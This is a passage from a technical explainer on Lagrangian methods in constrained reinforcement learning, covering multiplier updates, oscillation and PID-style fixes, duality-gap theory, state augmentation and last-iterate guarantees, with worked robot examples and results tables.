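An operator also can't tell from a percentage whether the agent can achieve it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a uniform budget of 20 across six simulated tasks left returns near zero on two of them. Budgets that are reasonable individually can also interfere with each other. Roy and colleagues found that limiting jumping in the Arena delayed learning to stay out of lava, because the character can cross lava by jumping over it. Some combinations are impossible to satisfy. An operator might ask the can-collecting robot for at least 5.5 cans and at most 0.1 rescues a day, but no policy within that rescue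 budget collects more than 5.28 cans. The multipliers would keep rising until someone relaxed one of the limits.

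## How the Lagrangian method adjusts a penalty until the constraint holds

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it when the agent stays under it. Designers therefore don't have to guess a fixed weight for each task and budget.

### Deriving the update

The Lagrangian moves the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d into the objective:

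L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). A designer who wants the highest L against this opponent must therefore stay within budget and maximise the return, which is the original problem:

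max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

The Lagrangian method solves the problem with the two steps in the opposite order. It looks for the λ that minimises

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

This is easier because, for a fixed λ, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The term λd can be dropped because it is the same for every policy. Changing the order never lowers the answer, and it leaves the answer unchanged under conditions that the next section examines.

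For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C(π). D is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, and its slope at λ is d − J_C for the policy that is best at that λ. To move downhill on D, the algorithm steps against the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The complete loop is then:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Run it and average the total cost over the episodes to estimate J_C.
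3. Raise λ by η times the excess if J_C is above d, or lower it by η times the shortfall if J_C is below d, but never below zero.
4. Repeat.

The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the budget. In the second case, the agent stays within the budget without a penalty.

### Two routes, worked through

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and an average of 0.5 near misses per trip, or a slow route, with a return of 6 and an average of 0.1. The constraint allows at most 0.2 near misses per trip on average. The best policy within that limit takes the fast route on a quarter of trips. It averages 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 near misses per trip, and its average return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

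With a multiplier λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.5λ and the slow one 6 − 0.1λ, so they tie at λ = 10. The Lagrangian is 10 − 0.3λ for the fast route and 6 + 0.1λ for the slow one, so D(λ) is V-shaped. Its minimum, at λ = 10, is 7, which equals the best constrained return.

To find this multiplier, the algorithm starts from zero and uses a step size of 5. We assume for now that the robot always learns the better route within one round and takes the slow one if they tie. A round on the fast route changes λ by 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = +1.5, and a round on the slow route changes it by 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5.

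| Round | λ during the round | Route | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 9 | fast | +1.5 each time |
| 8 | 10.5 | slow | −0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | slow | −0.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | fast | +1.5 |
| 11 | 11 | slow | −0.5 |
| 12 | 10.5 | slow | −0.5 |
| 13 | 10 | slow | −0.5 |
| 14 | 9.5 | fast | +1.5 |

From round 10, each fast round is followed by three slow ones. The average cost over this cycle is 0.2 and the average return is 7, the same as for the best mix, but no single round has a cost of 0.2. If training stops at round 14, the resulting robot always takes the fast route.

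The average has to approach the budget because λ is a running total. As long as it never reaches zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excesses so far. Dividing by the number of rounds K gives

average cost − d = (λ now − λ at the start) / (η K).

Since λ stays near 10, the right-hand side shrinks as K grows. After 100 rounds the average cost is 0.22, and after 1,000 it is 0.202. The excess cost from early rounds still counts toward the average, but its effect shrinks with each new round.

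A smaller step size does not stop the switching. With η = 0.5, the multiplier stays within about 0.1 of 10, but the robot still changes route in the same one-to-three pattern. The robot also needs 67 fast rounds, instead of seven, to reach the tie.

### Why the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy

The slope of D at λ depends on the cost of the policy that is best at that λ. In practice the policy is a neural network that improves gradually, so the measured cost partly reflects an earlier value of λ. If the robot needed 40 rounds to unlearn the fast route, λ would rise by another 60 after the point where the two routes tie, reaching 70. The slow route would then score 6 − 7 = −1, and the robot would do better standing still, which has no return and no cost. With a step size of 0.5, λ would reach only 16, and the slow route would still score higher than standing still.

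A slow multiplier is therefore a way of giving the policy time to catch up. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this into a convergence proof for an algorithm known as RCPO. Three components learn at different speeds. The fastest is the critic, a network that predicts the discounted total of r − λc from each state. The policy learns from the critic's predictions at an intermediate speed, and the multiplier is the slowest. If η₁(k) is the multiplier's step size at update k and η₂(k) is the policy's, the proof requires

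Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞, and η₁(k) / η₂(k) → 0.

The first condition lets both quantities move as far as they need to. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. The third makes λ change so little between policy updates that the policy eventually learns as if λ were constant. Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three.

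Tessler and colleagues prove that the process then converges, with probability 1, to a policy that respects the limit. The proof makes the strong assumption that a policy is already within the limit whenever no small change to it can lower its cost. Without this assumption, the learner could get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit, however large λ became. The theorem also guarantees only that the final policy respects the limit, and a much better policy within the limit may exist.

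RCPO can handle limits that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average motor torque. A critic cannot easily learn such an average, because its predictions rely on discounting. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the policy on a discounted penalty but adjust the multiplier using the actual constraint, measured over whole episodes. The penalty and the constraint need to agree only roughly. For example, a policy that applies no torque satisfies both, so the discounted penalty can still lead the learner to a policy that meets the limit.

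They tested this on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. Each cell in the table gives the average torque and then the reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
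| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 stops the half-cheetah from earning any reward, reduces the ant's reward by less than a quarter, and leaves the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit. RCPO ends near the limit for five of the six robots, although it is slightly over for three of them. The walker meets the limit without any penalty and earns more than five times as much reward that way as it does with RCPO, so adjusting the penalty makes its result worse.

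The experiments do not fully meet the theorem's conditions on learning rates. The multiplier did learn more slowly than the policy, at a rate of 0.0000005 compared with 0.0003, but its rate hardly decayed during training. The critic should be the fastest of the three, but it learned at half the policy's rate.

### PPO-Lagrangian

The version that most later work uses as a baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues included in their benchmark. OpenAI reported with some surprise that it did better there than constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method that limits the cost of each policy update. PPO learns from advantages: estimates of how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the modified version. It computes one advantage for the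 reward, A_R, and another for the cost, A_C, and trains the policy on

(A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

The division leaves the best policy unchanged and keeps both weights at or below 1, like the normalised multipliers of Roy and colleagues. The update derived above adjusts the multiplier, using the average cost of recent episodes as J_C.

The multiplier is slow here mainly because it changes less often than the policy. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, for instance, it changes once every 20,000 steps of experience, and PPO makes 20 rounds of policy updates between changes.

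PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to λ's starting value and how fast it is updated. According to OmniSafe, setting either too high can leave the agent with a low reward, and setting them too low can leave it violating the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) also found in navigation and locomotion tests that a high starting value often made PPO-Lagrangian overly cautious, while a low one could cause long periods of violation.

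### Why the cost oscillates

The robot above switched routes abruptly because it always learned the better one immediately. Gradual learning removes the jumps, but the cost still does not settle. Let p be the share of trips on the fast route, and suppose that each round of training changes p by 0.05 × (10 − λ), so that p rises while λ is below 10 and falls while λ is above 10. The expected cost is 0.1 + 0.4p, so a step size of 5 changes λ by 2 × (p − 0.25) per round.

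Suppose λ starts at 10 and p at 0.45. The cost is 0.28, which is over budget, so λ rises and p begins to fall. When p reaches 0.25, the cost equals the budget, but λ is now at its peak of about 11.3, so p keeps falling. λ does not return to 10 until p has fallen to about 0.05. By then the robot is well under budget, so λ keeps dropping and p climbs again. One cycle takes about 20 rounds, with the cost swinging between 0.12 and 0.28, and the swings continue indefinitely.

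Engineers know this pattern from controllers that respond only to accumulated error. A thermostat that set the heater according to the sum of all past shortfalls in temperature would still be heating at full power when the room reached the right temperature. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the standard multiplier update is this kind of controller, called an integral controller, because λ is the running total of the excess cost. In their training curves, the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, as in the example.

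*SGPC* (2026) places the worst swings near the cost limit. Once the policy is within the limit, λ starts to fall, which weakens the penalty while the agent still needs it. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how inaccurate cost predictions early in training also make λ fluctuate or drift. The risk is greater for algorithms that reuse old experience, because that experience came from policies that behaved differently.

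### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is the standard engineering remedy for such swings. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier. After each round they compute three quantities from the measured cost:

- the current excess, Δ = J_C − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
- the latest rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).

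The multiplier is then

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D are settings that the designer chooses. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the standard update with step size K_I.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, depends only on the present excess. It adds to the penalty as soon as the cost goes over budget and stops adding to it as soon as the cost comes back, so it does not prolong the swing as the running total does. In the gradual version of the two-route example, with K_I = 5 as before and K_P = 5, successive peaks in the cost are 0.28, 0.229 and 0.210. With the integral term alone, the cost would peak at 0.28 every time.

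A proportional term alone cannot hold the cost at the budget. The robot divides its trips between the two routes only if λ is 10. With K_P = 50 and no integral term, λ is 10 only while the cost exceeds the budget by Δ = 0.2, so the cost settles at 0.4, twice the budget. An integral term can keep λ at 10 after the cost has fallen to the budget, because it depends on the accumulated excess.

The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the penalty while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the budget. It can therefore prevent an overshoot that the other two terms would only correct. Stooke and colleagues set it to zero when the cost falls, so that it never slows an improvement. They also smooth the proportional and derivative inputs over several rounds, because measured costs are noisy and the differences between them are noisier.

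They tested the rule on Safety Gym tasks. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons among obstacles, the standard update produced large swings in cost at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. A proportional gain of 1 damped these swings. In a separate run on the same task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot but slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

With a large enough step size, the standard update can also suppress the swings, but the agent then earns less reward. At a step size of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between its extremes in the first few hundred updates, so at any moment the policy was learning almost entirely from the reward or almost entirely from the cost. With proportional control and a step size of 0.001, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the policy could keep improving on the task. Across the four tasks studied, adding proportional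 control reduced the total violation during training at all step sizes below about 0.1.

The gains still depend on units. If the delivery robot's returns were ten times as large, the routes would score equally at λ = 100, and the standard update with a step size of 5 would need 67 fast rounds to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's contribution to each policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. When they multiplied one task's rewards by 0.1 and by 10, learning followed almost the same course, but without the correction it differed drastically.

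### Newer ways of moving the multiplier

Several methods from 2026 give the multiplier information beyond the accumulated excess. *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a penalty on the rate of change of the cost, much like a derivative term. Cheng and colleagues change the objective, using the classical augmented Lagrangian. In the notation used here, and for a policy close to the budget, it subtracts (ρ/2)(J_C − d)² from the Lagrangian. In the two-route example, every mix of the two routes has the same Lagrangian value of 7 at λ = 10, so the robot has no incentive to choose the right mix. Subtracting the squared term gives the highest value to the mix with a cost of exactly 0.2.

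Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. Their method makes two changes. It first replaces the fixed budget with one that begins at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. If the cost starts at 0.5 and is not yet changing, the temporary budget after t rounds is

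d + (0.5 − d)(1 + ct) e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With d = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the temporary budget is 0.42 after 10 rounds, 0.32 after 20 and 0.21 after 50. The multiplier no longer has to eliminate the whole initial gap at once, which is a common cause of overshoot.

The second change adds an observer, which keeps a running estimate of how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier. For example, as the agent gets better at earning reward, it may move faster and hit more obstacles. The standard update raises λ only after the extra cost has accumulated, whereas the observer estimates the drift from recent changes in cost and compensates for it directly. Zhang and colleagues show that the PID rule is a special case of their rule.

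The table gives the share of training during which the cost was over the limit, for two simulated tasks and three underlying learning algorithms:

| Task and algorithm | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushes a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Car pushes a box, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| Racecar reaches goals, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racecar reaches goals, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
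| Racecar reaches goals, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Across all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in how often agents exceeded the limit, up to 89% in the size of the excess and up to 67% in average cost. However, the method made little difference in the last row of the table, and in most rows the agent still spent more than 40% of its training over the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also present the method as easy to tune because every setting they tried beat both older updates, but the choice of setting still mattered a great deal. On the racecar task with PPO, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training spent over the limit from 20% to 70%, close to PID's 79% in the same comparison.

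Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for a fixed policy with cost J_C and budget d, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is a straight line, λ(d − J_C). If λ can range from zero to some maximum, the value that minimises this term is zero when the cost is below budget and the maximum when it is above. The standard update avoids this jump by taking small steps, which cause the lag. Adding a term λ²/(2β) makes the minimising λ change continuously with cost. It equals β(J_C − d), up to the maximum, when the cost is over budget, and zero otherwise. However, the penalty then appears only after a violation.

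Structural Dual Adaptation therefore adds a second cost estimate, m(λ), which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. Below its maximum, the multiplier satisfies

λ = β (J_C + m(λ) − d),

or is zero if J_C + m(0) is at or below d. A numerical search solves this equation after each batch of episodes, so λ has no step size and no memory of earlier rounds. If the best-paying episodes are also the costly ones, m is large, and the penalty rises before the average cost reaches the budget. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty begins at half the budget.

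In tests with a speed limit and a budget of 25, the share of logged updates over the budget fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7% for a four-legged robot, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for a two-legged one. The four-legged robot's final rewards were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. The multiplier moved about ten times as far per update as in PPO-Lagrangian, so a multiplier that is not a running total can change quickly and still be stable.

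Yu and colleagues also tested their method on HASARD, a benchmark with six tasks at three levels of difficulty, in which agents see only images. Their method kept the average cost within budget in all 18 settings, and in each it had the highest average reward of the methods that met the budget. The results for the other methods came from archived runs, which did not include ADRC.

Without the running total, nothing forces the cost to settle at d. In the two-route example, both routes have the same penalised return at λ = 10, so m equals J_C and the equation becomes 10 = β(2 J_C − 0.2). The cost settles at the budget of 0.2 only if β = 50. With β = 25 it settles at 0.3, which is over budget, and with β = 100 it settles at 0.15, which leaves part of the budget unused. Yu and colleagues prove that their method can reach the exact optimum if β has the right value, but the formula for that value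 contains the optimal multiplier, which the method is meant to find. They used β = 0.1 throughout their main experiments, and the costs were often well below the budget. In one HASARD setting, the cost was 12.8 against a budget of 50.

### No update rule wins everywhere

Papers that introduce an update rule usually test it at one budget per task. Spoor and colleagues, who did not propose a new rule, compared a fixed multiplier, the standard update and PID at two budgets on each of eight tasks. They did ten runs for every setting and for each of the 25 fixed weights in their sweep, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

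For each task, the sweep gives a curve of the best return at each level of cost. The curve's slope is the return gained per unit of extra cost, which in theory is also the right multiplier at that point. In the two-route example, the curve is a straight line from a return of 6 at a cost of 0.1 to a return of 10 at a cost of 0.5. Its slope is 10 everywhere, so no fixed multiplier can select a cost between the two ends, as with the can-collecting robot.

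The measured curves differ in shape between tasks. In a task where the agent presses buttons, the curve is close to a straight line. For a one-legged hopping robot, it is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Budgets of 10 and 200 therefore pose quite different problems for the same robot.

The eight tasks with two budgets each make 16 comparisons. Judged by average cost and return at the end of training, the results were:

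| How λ is set | Within budget | Highest return among the methods within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Standard update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining comparison, none of the three met the budget. The ranking on a single task often changed with the budget. For example, on the box-pushing task, only the standard update met a budget of 10, and only PID met a budget of 25.

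PID's worst miss was on Point Goal, a task in which a simple robot travels to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. With a budget of 10, it ended at an average cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34. The standard update ended at a cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62, and the fixed multiplier at 8.49 and 5.80. PID's higher return doesn't count in its favour, because the agent got it by far exceeding the budget.

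The choice of gains may explain this. Spoor and colleagues ran PID only with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which they describe as the most common setting in practice. Because K_D was zero, they were testing proportional-integral control. With that integral gain, an excess of 17 per update adds only about 3 to the multiplier over a run's 1,750 updates, so λ may still have been climbing when training stopped. The standard update, by comparison, had a step size of 0.035. Stooke and colleagues got their damping with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, thousands of times larger than the 0.0001 used here. The study is therefore good evidence that PID can fail badly with common settings, but weak evidence about what it can do with well-chosen gains.

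Averages over ten runs also hide large differences between runs. On the box-pushing task with a budget of 10, the standard update had an average cost of 8.88 with a standard deviation of 3.66, so a designer who trains only one agent could easily get one that breaks the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than they need, but did not test how much stricter it would have to be.

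## What the Lagrangian guarantee proves and where it stops

The Lagrangian method minimises D(λ), the best penalised return for a given multiplier λ. The minimum, D*, could be higher than the best constrained return, P*, and the difference D* − P* is the duality gap. A large gap would mean that the method was solving a different problem from the one the designer posed. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero, even though expected return is not a concave function of the policy and general optimisation theory therefore gives no reason to expect this.

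### The theorem and its proof

The theorem requires the reward and every cost to be bounded. It also requires Slater's condition, which means that some policy must satisfy every constraint with J_C strictly below d. States and actions may be continuous, but the agent must be free to use any policy, including randomised ones.

Let P(b) be the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most the budget b. The proof concerns how P(b) depends on b.

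1. Take two budgets, b₁ and b₂, and the best policy for each. Call their occupancy measures ν₁ and ν₂.
2. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so the weighted average μν₁ + (1 − μ)ν₂ is the occupancy measure of some policy, for any μ between 0 and 1.
3. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. That policy therefore earns μP(b₁) + (1 − μ)P(b₂) and costs at most μb₁ + (1 − μ)b₂.
4. The best return at the averaged budget is at least as high as this policy's return, so P is a concave function.

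Plotting P(b) against b shows why concavity closes the gap. For each slope λ, the line that touches the curve from above has height D(λ) at b = d. Minimising D means tilting the line, while keeping it touching the curve, until this height is as low as possible. If the curve is concave, some line touches it at d itself, and the height there is P(d), the answer to the original problem. If the curve had a dent at d, every such line would pass above the curve there, and the gap would be the vertical distance from the lowest line to the curve. Slater's condition keeps d away from the left end of the curve, where the touching line might have to be vertical and λ infinite.

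The can-collecting robot's graph of best return against budget has such a dent if its designer allows only deterministic policies. The best return is then 4.8 cans for any budget below 0.25 rescues a day, and it jumps to 6 at 0.25. At a budget of 0.1, the straight line between the points at budgets of 0 and 0.25 has a height of 5.28 cans, so the gap is 0.48 cans. Randomised policies remove the dent because they can reach every point on that line.

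The room to spare also limits how large the multiplier can be. If a policy π̄ stays below the budget by a margin ζ, its penalised return is J_R(π̄) + λζ. At the best multiplier λ*, no policy's penalised return exceeds P*, so

λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π̄)) / ζ.

For the robot, recharging when low leaves a margin of 0.1, so the bound on the multiplier is (5.28 − 4.8) / 0.1 = 4.8, the value at which its two policies tie. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100. A margin of 1 therefore limits the multiplier to 100, but a margin of 0.01 limits it only to 10,000. The theorem does not cover a budget of zero, which leaves no margin because costs are never negative. With finitely many states, the duality gap is still zero in that case because the problem is a linear program, but the bound on the multiplier no longer applies.

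*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) extends a version of the result to constraints that give bad outcomes more weight than an average does, provided the constraints meet a further condition.

### When the policy is a neural network

A network can represent only some policies, and their occupancy measures need not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues therefore ask how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. Suppose that for every policy, some choice of network weights keeps the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities to at most ε in every state. These differences affect which states come next, so errors could build up over a long run, but discounting limits the total absolute difference between the two occupancy measures to at most ε / (1 − γ).

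With return and cost expressed as averages per step, the lowest value of D then falls short of P* by at most

(B_R + λ_ε B_C) × ε / (1 − γ).

Here B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. Paternain and colleagues state the bound for discounted totals, but their limit on the occupancy measures implies that those totals need another factor of 1 / (1 − γ). The error vanishes as the network improves, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a multiplier of 10 and rewards and costs of at most 1, a network accurate to 0.001 has an error bound of 1.1 per step, which is more than the largest reward. Lowering the bound to 0.011 requires a network accurate to 0.00001.

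Paternain and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment. An agent has to cross a grid by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They limited the policy by grouping neighbouring cells and making the agent behave the same way throughout each group. The gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn the task.

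They also concede that most networks in use do not meet their condition. A typical robot controller outputs the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. Such a controller cannot avoid an obstacle by steering hard left half the time and hard right the other half, because it would often drive straight ahead and hit the obstacle.

A further theorem about the training loop assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose penalised return is within δ of the best. Under this assumption, the multiplier updates bring D(λ) close to P* in a limited number of rounds, with a remaining error that depends on δ, the step size and the network. On the grid, the gap between D(λ) and P* effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path solver chose the policy in each round, and shrank more slowly with one gradient step per round. These results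 all concern the value D(λ) rather than the policy that a designer needs.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the Lagrangian method finds the right value but no usable policy. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁, at least a third in R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Written as a cost constraint, each step outside R₁ has a cost of 1, and the average cost per step must be at most 2/3. R₂ has a separate constraint of the same form.

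The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, and no policy can do better, because the two requirements leave at most a third for R₀.

Write x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the long-run shares of time. The Lagrangian is

x₀ + λ₁(x₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(x₂ − 1/3),

so for fixed multipliers the agent earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The best response depends on which of these is largest:

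| Multipliers | Best policy | x₀, x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ < λ₂ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₂ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ > 1 and λ₂ > λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Every policy | Anything possible |

In each of the first four rows, the agent leaves one place unvisited. Other ties do not help either. For example, if the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, which leaves only half for two places that each require a third.

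At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 the Lagrangian is x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − 2/3 = 1/3 for every policy. This equals the best constrained value, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem guarantees. But an agent that never visits R₂ also scores 1/3, so knowing the best multipliers doesn't help in choosing a policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers. However, suboptimal policies may maximise it too. This must happen whenever the constrained problem can only be solved with randomness, because some deterministic policy always maximises a fixed weighted reward. In the two-route example, choosing among the tied policies only required finding the share of fast trips. In the monitoring problem, every policy ties, so choosing among them means solving the original problem.

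In a simulation of 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each, the standard method kept switching between leaving R₁ at once and never leaving it. The multiplier λ₁ passed 1 at around rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until about rollout 390,000. The agent met the requirement on average over training, but a designer who stopped at any given rollout could not rely on the resulting policy to meet it.

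### Averaging the policies from training

The classical answer is to save every policy produced during training and deploy a mixed policy that picks one of them at random. Several proofs show that, given enough training rounds, this mixed policy achieves the best return and meets the budgets to within any chosen error.

In the monitoring problem, one such mixture alternates between R₀ and R₁ with probability 1/3, alternates between R₀ and R₂ with probability 1/3, and stays in R₁ or in R₂ with probability 1/6 each. On average, the agent spends a third of its time in each place. But every policy it could draw leaves either R₁ or R₂ unwatched for the whole deployment, so a single robot would not provide good coverage, though a fleet of a hundred might.

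When there are few states, the designer can average the occupancy measures and convert the result into one policy, as Szepesvári does, which gives exactly the fair coin. This is hard with neural networks because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their policies. Nobody has a compact description of the average, so the designer would have to store every network from training.

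### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adjusting the multipliers λ after training. They treat λ as part of the state, so the policy takes both the agent's situation and the current multipliers as input. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ, without updating it, and trains the policy to respond optimally to each. During deployment, the multipliers start at zero, and after every T₀ steps the agent applies the usual update using its average cost over those steps.

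In the monitoring problem, the multiplier λ₁ acts as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind on its visits to R₁. As soon as λ₁ passes 1, the agent goes to R₁, without any relearning, and stays until a different deficit determines where it goes. The cut-off at zero limits how much credit the agent can build up by exceeding a requirement.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost then stays within every budget with probability 1, and that the expected long-run return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size η. They assume that:

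- some policy meets every constraint with room to spare;
- the costs are bounded;
- the average over each stretch of T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost (a more technical version of the theorem relaxes this);
- the policy really does maximise the Lagrangian at each λ that comes up.

The test environment was a square area with four regions that needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The budget only adds a constant to the training reward, so an operator could change it later without retraining, provided the new multipliers stay within the range covered in training.

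The guarantee applies to a deployment as a whole, and any single stretch may break the limits. It therefore suits a patrol that runs for months better than a task that ends after a few minutes. The agent also has to measure its costs while it works, which rules out costs that can only be measured in a laboratory. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to teams of agents. With a fixed step size, its multipliers stay within a bounded distance of their best values but need not reach them.

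### Guarantees for the final policy

Most designers want to train once and deploy the last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops. To make that safe, a method has to choose between the policies that tie at the best multiplier.

The augmented Lagrangian can do this by subtracting a squared term for the distance from the budget. In the monitoring problem, at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, this term is zero only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1/3, so only policies with the right shares of time achieve the highest score. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) proved that a method of this kind yields a final policy within ε of both the best return and the budgets. The squared term complicates the learning step, because the weight on the cost now depends on the policy's total cost and changes whenever the policy does.

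The proof assumes that a run can start in any state, which keeps the agent from overlooking part of the environment. Even the can-collecting robot breaks this assumption, since it always starts with a high battery. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), published by the same group in October, removes the assumption by breaking the tie differently. The agent receives a bonus of τ times its entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely, so exactly one policy is best for each multiplier. In the monitoring problem at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, all policies earn the same apart from the bonus, so the fair coin is best because it has the largest bonus.

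The entropy bonus rarely gives the exact answer. It rewards some randomness even where one action is clearly better, which lowers the return by an amount proportional to τ. A smaller error therefore requires a smaller bonus, but the best policy then changes more sharply with λ. The October method also adds a small penalty on the size of the multipliers, which gradually reduces the effect of old errors. The method changes λ so little in each round that the best policy hardly moves, and a single policy update is enough to track it. Once λ has settled, the algorithm trains the policy for deployment at that fixed value.

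The table shows how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Must every state be a possible start? | Evaluations | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | Yes | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Entropy bonus, one policy update per round | No | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, starting from an accurate first policy | No | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
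| Entropy bonus, policy almost fully retrained each round | No | 1/ε² | 4 times |

Some earlier results have nominally faster rates, but Lu and colleagues point out that these results cover only one constraint, hold only for very small ε, or depend on constants that can be arbitrarily large.

Both proofs cover policies stored as a table, with one entry for each state and action, and log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The features' error can be at most of order ε⁴ for the October method and ε¹⁶ for the May one, so with ε = 0.1 the May guarantee needs features accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶, up to a constant. The case of general neural networks is still open. In tests on simulated robots with neural-network policies, the augmented Lagrangian performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee, so the evidence so far doesn't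 show that it does better in complex settings.

### Tightening the budget to remove the remaining violation

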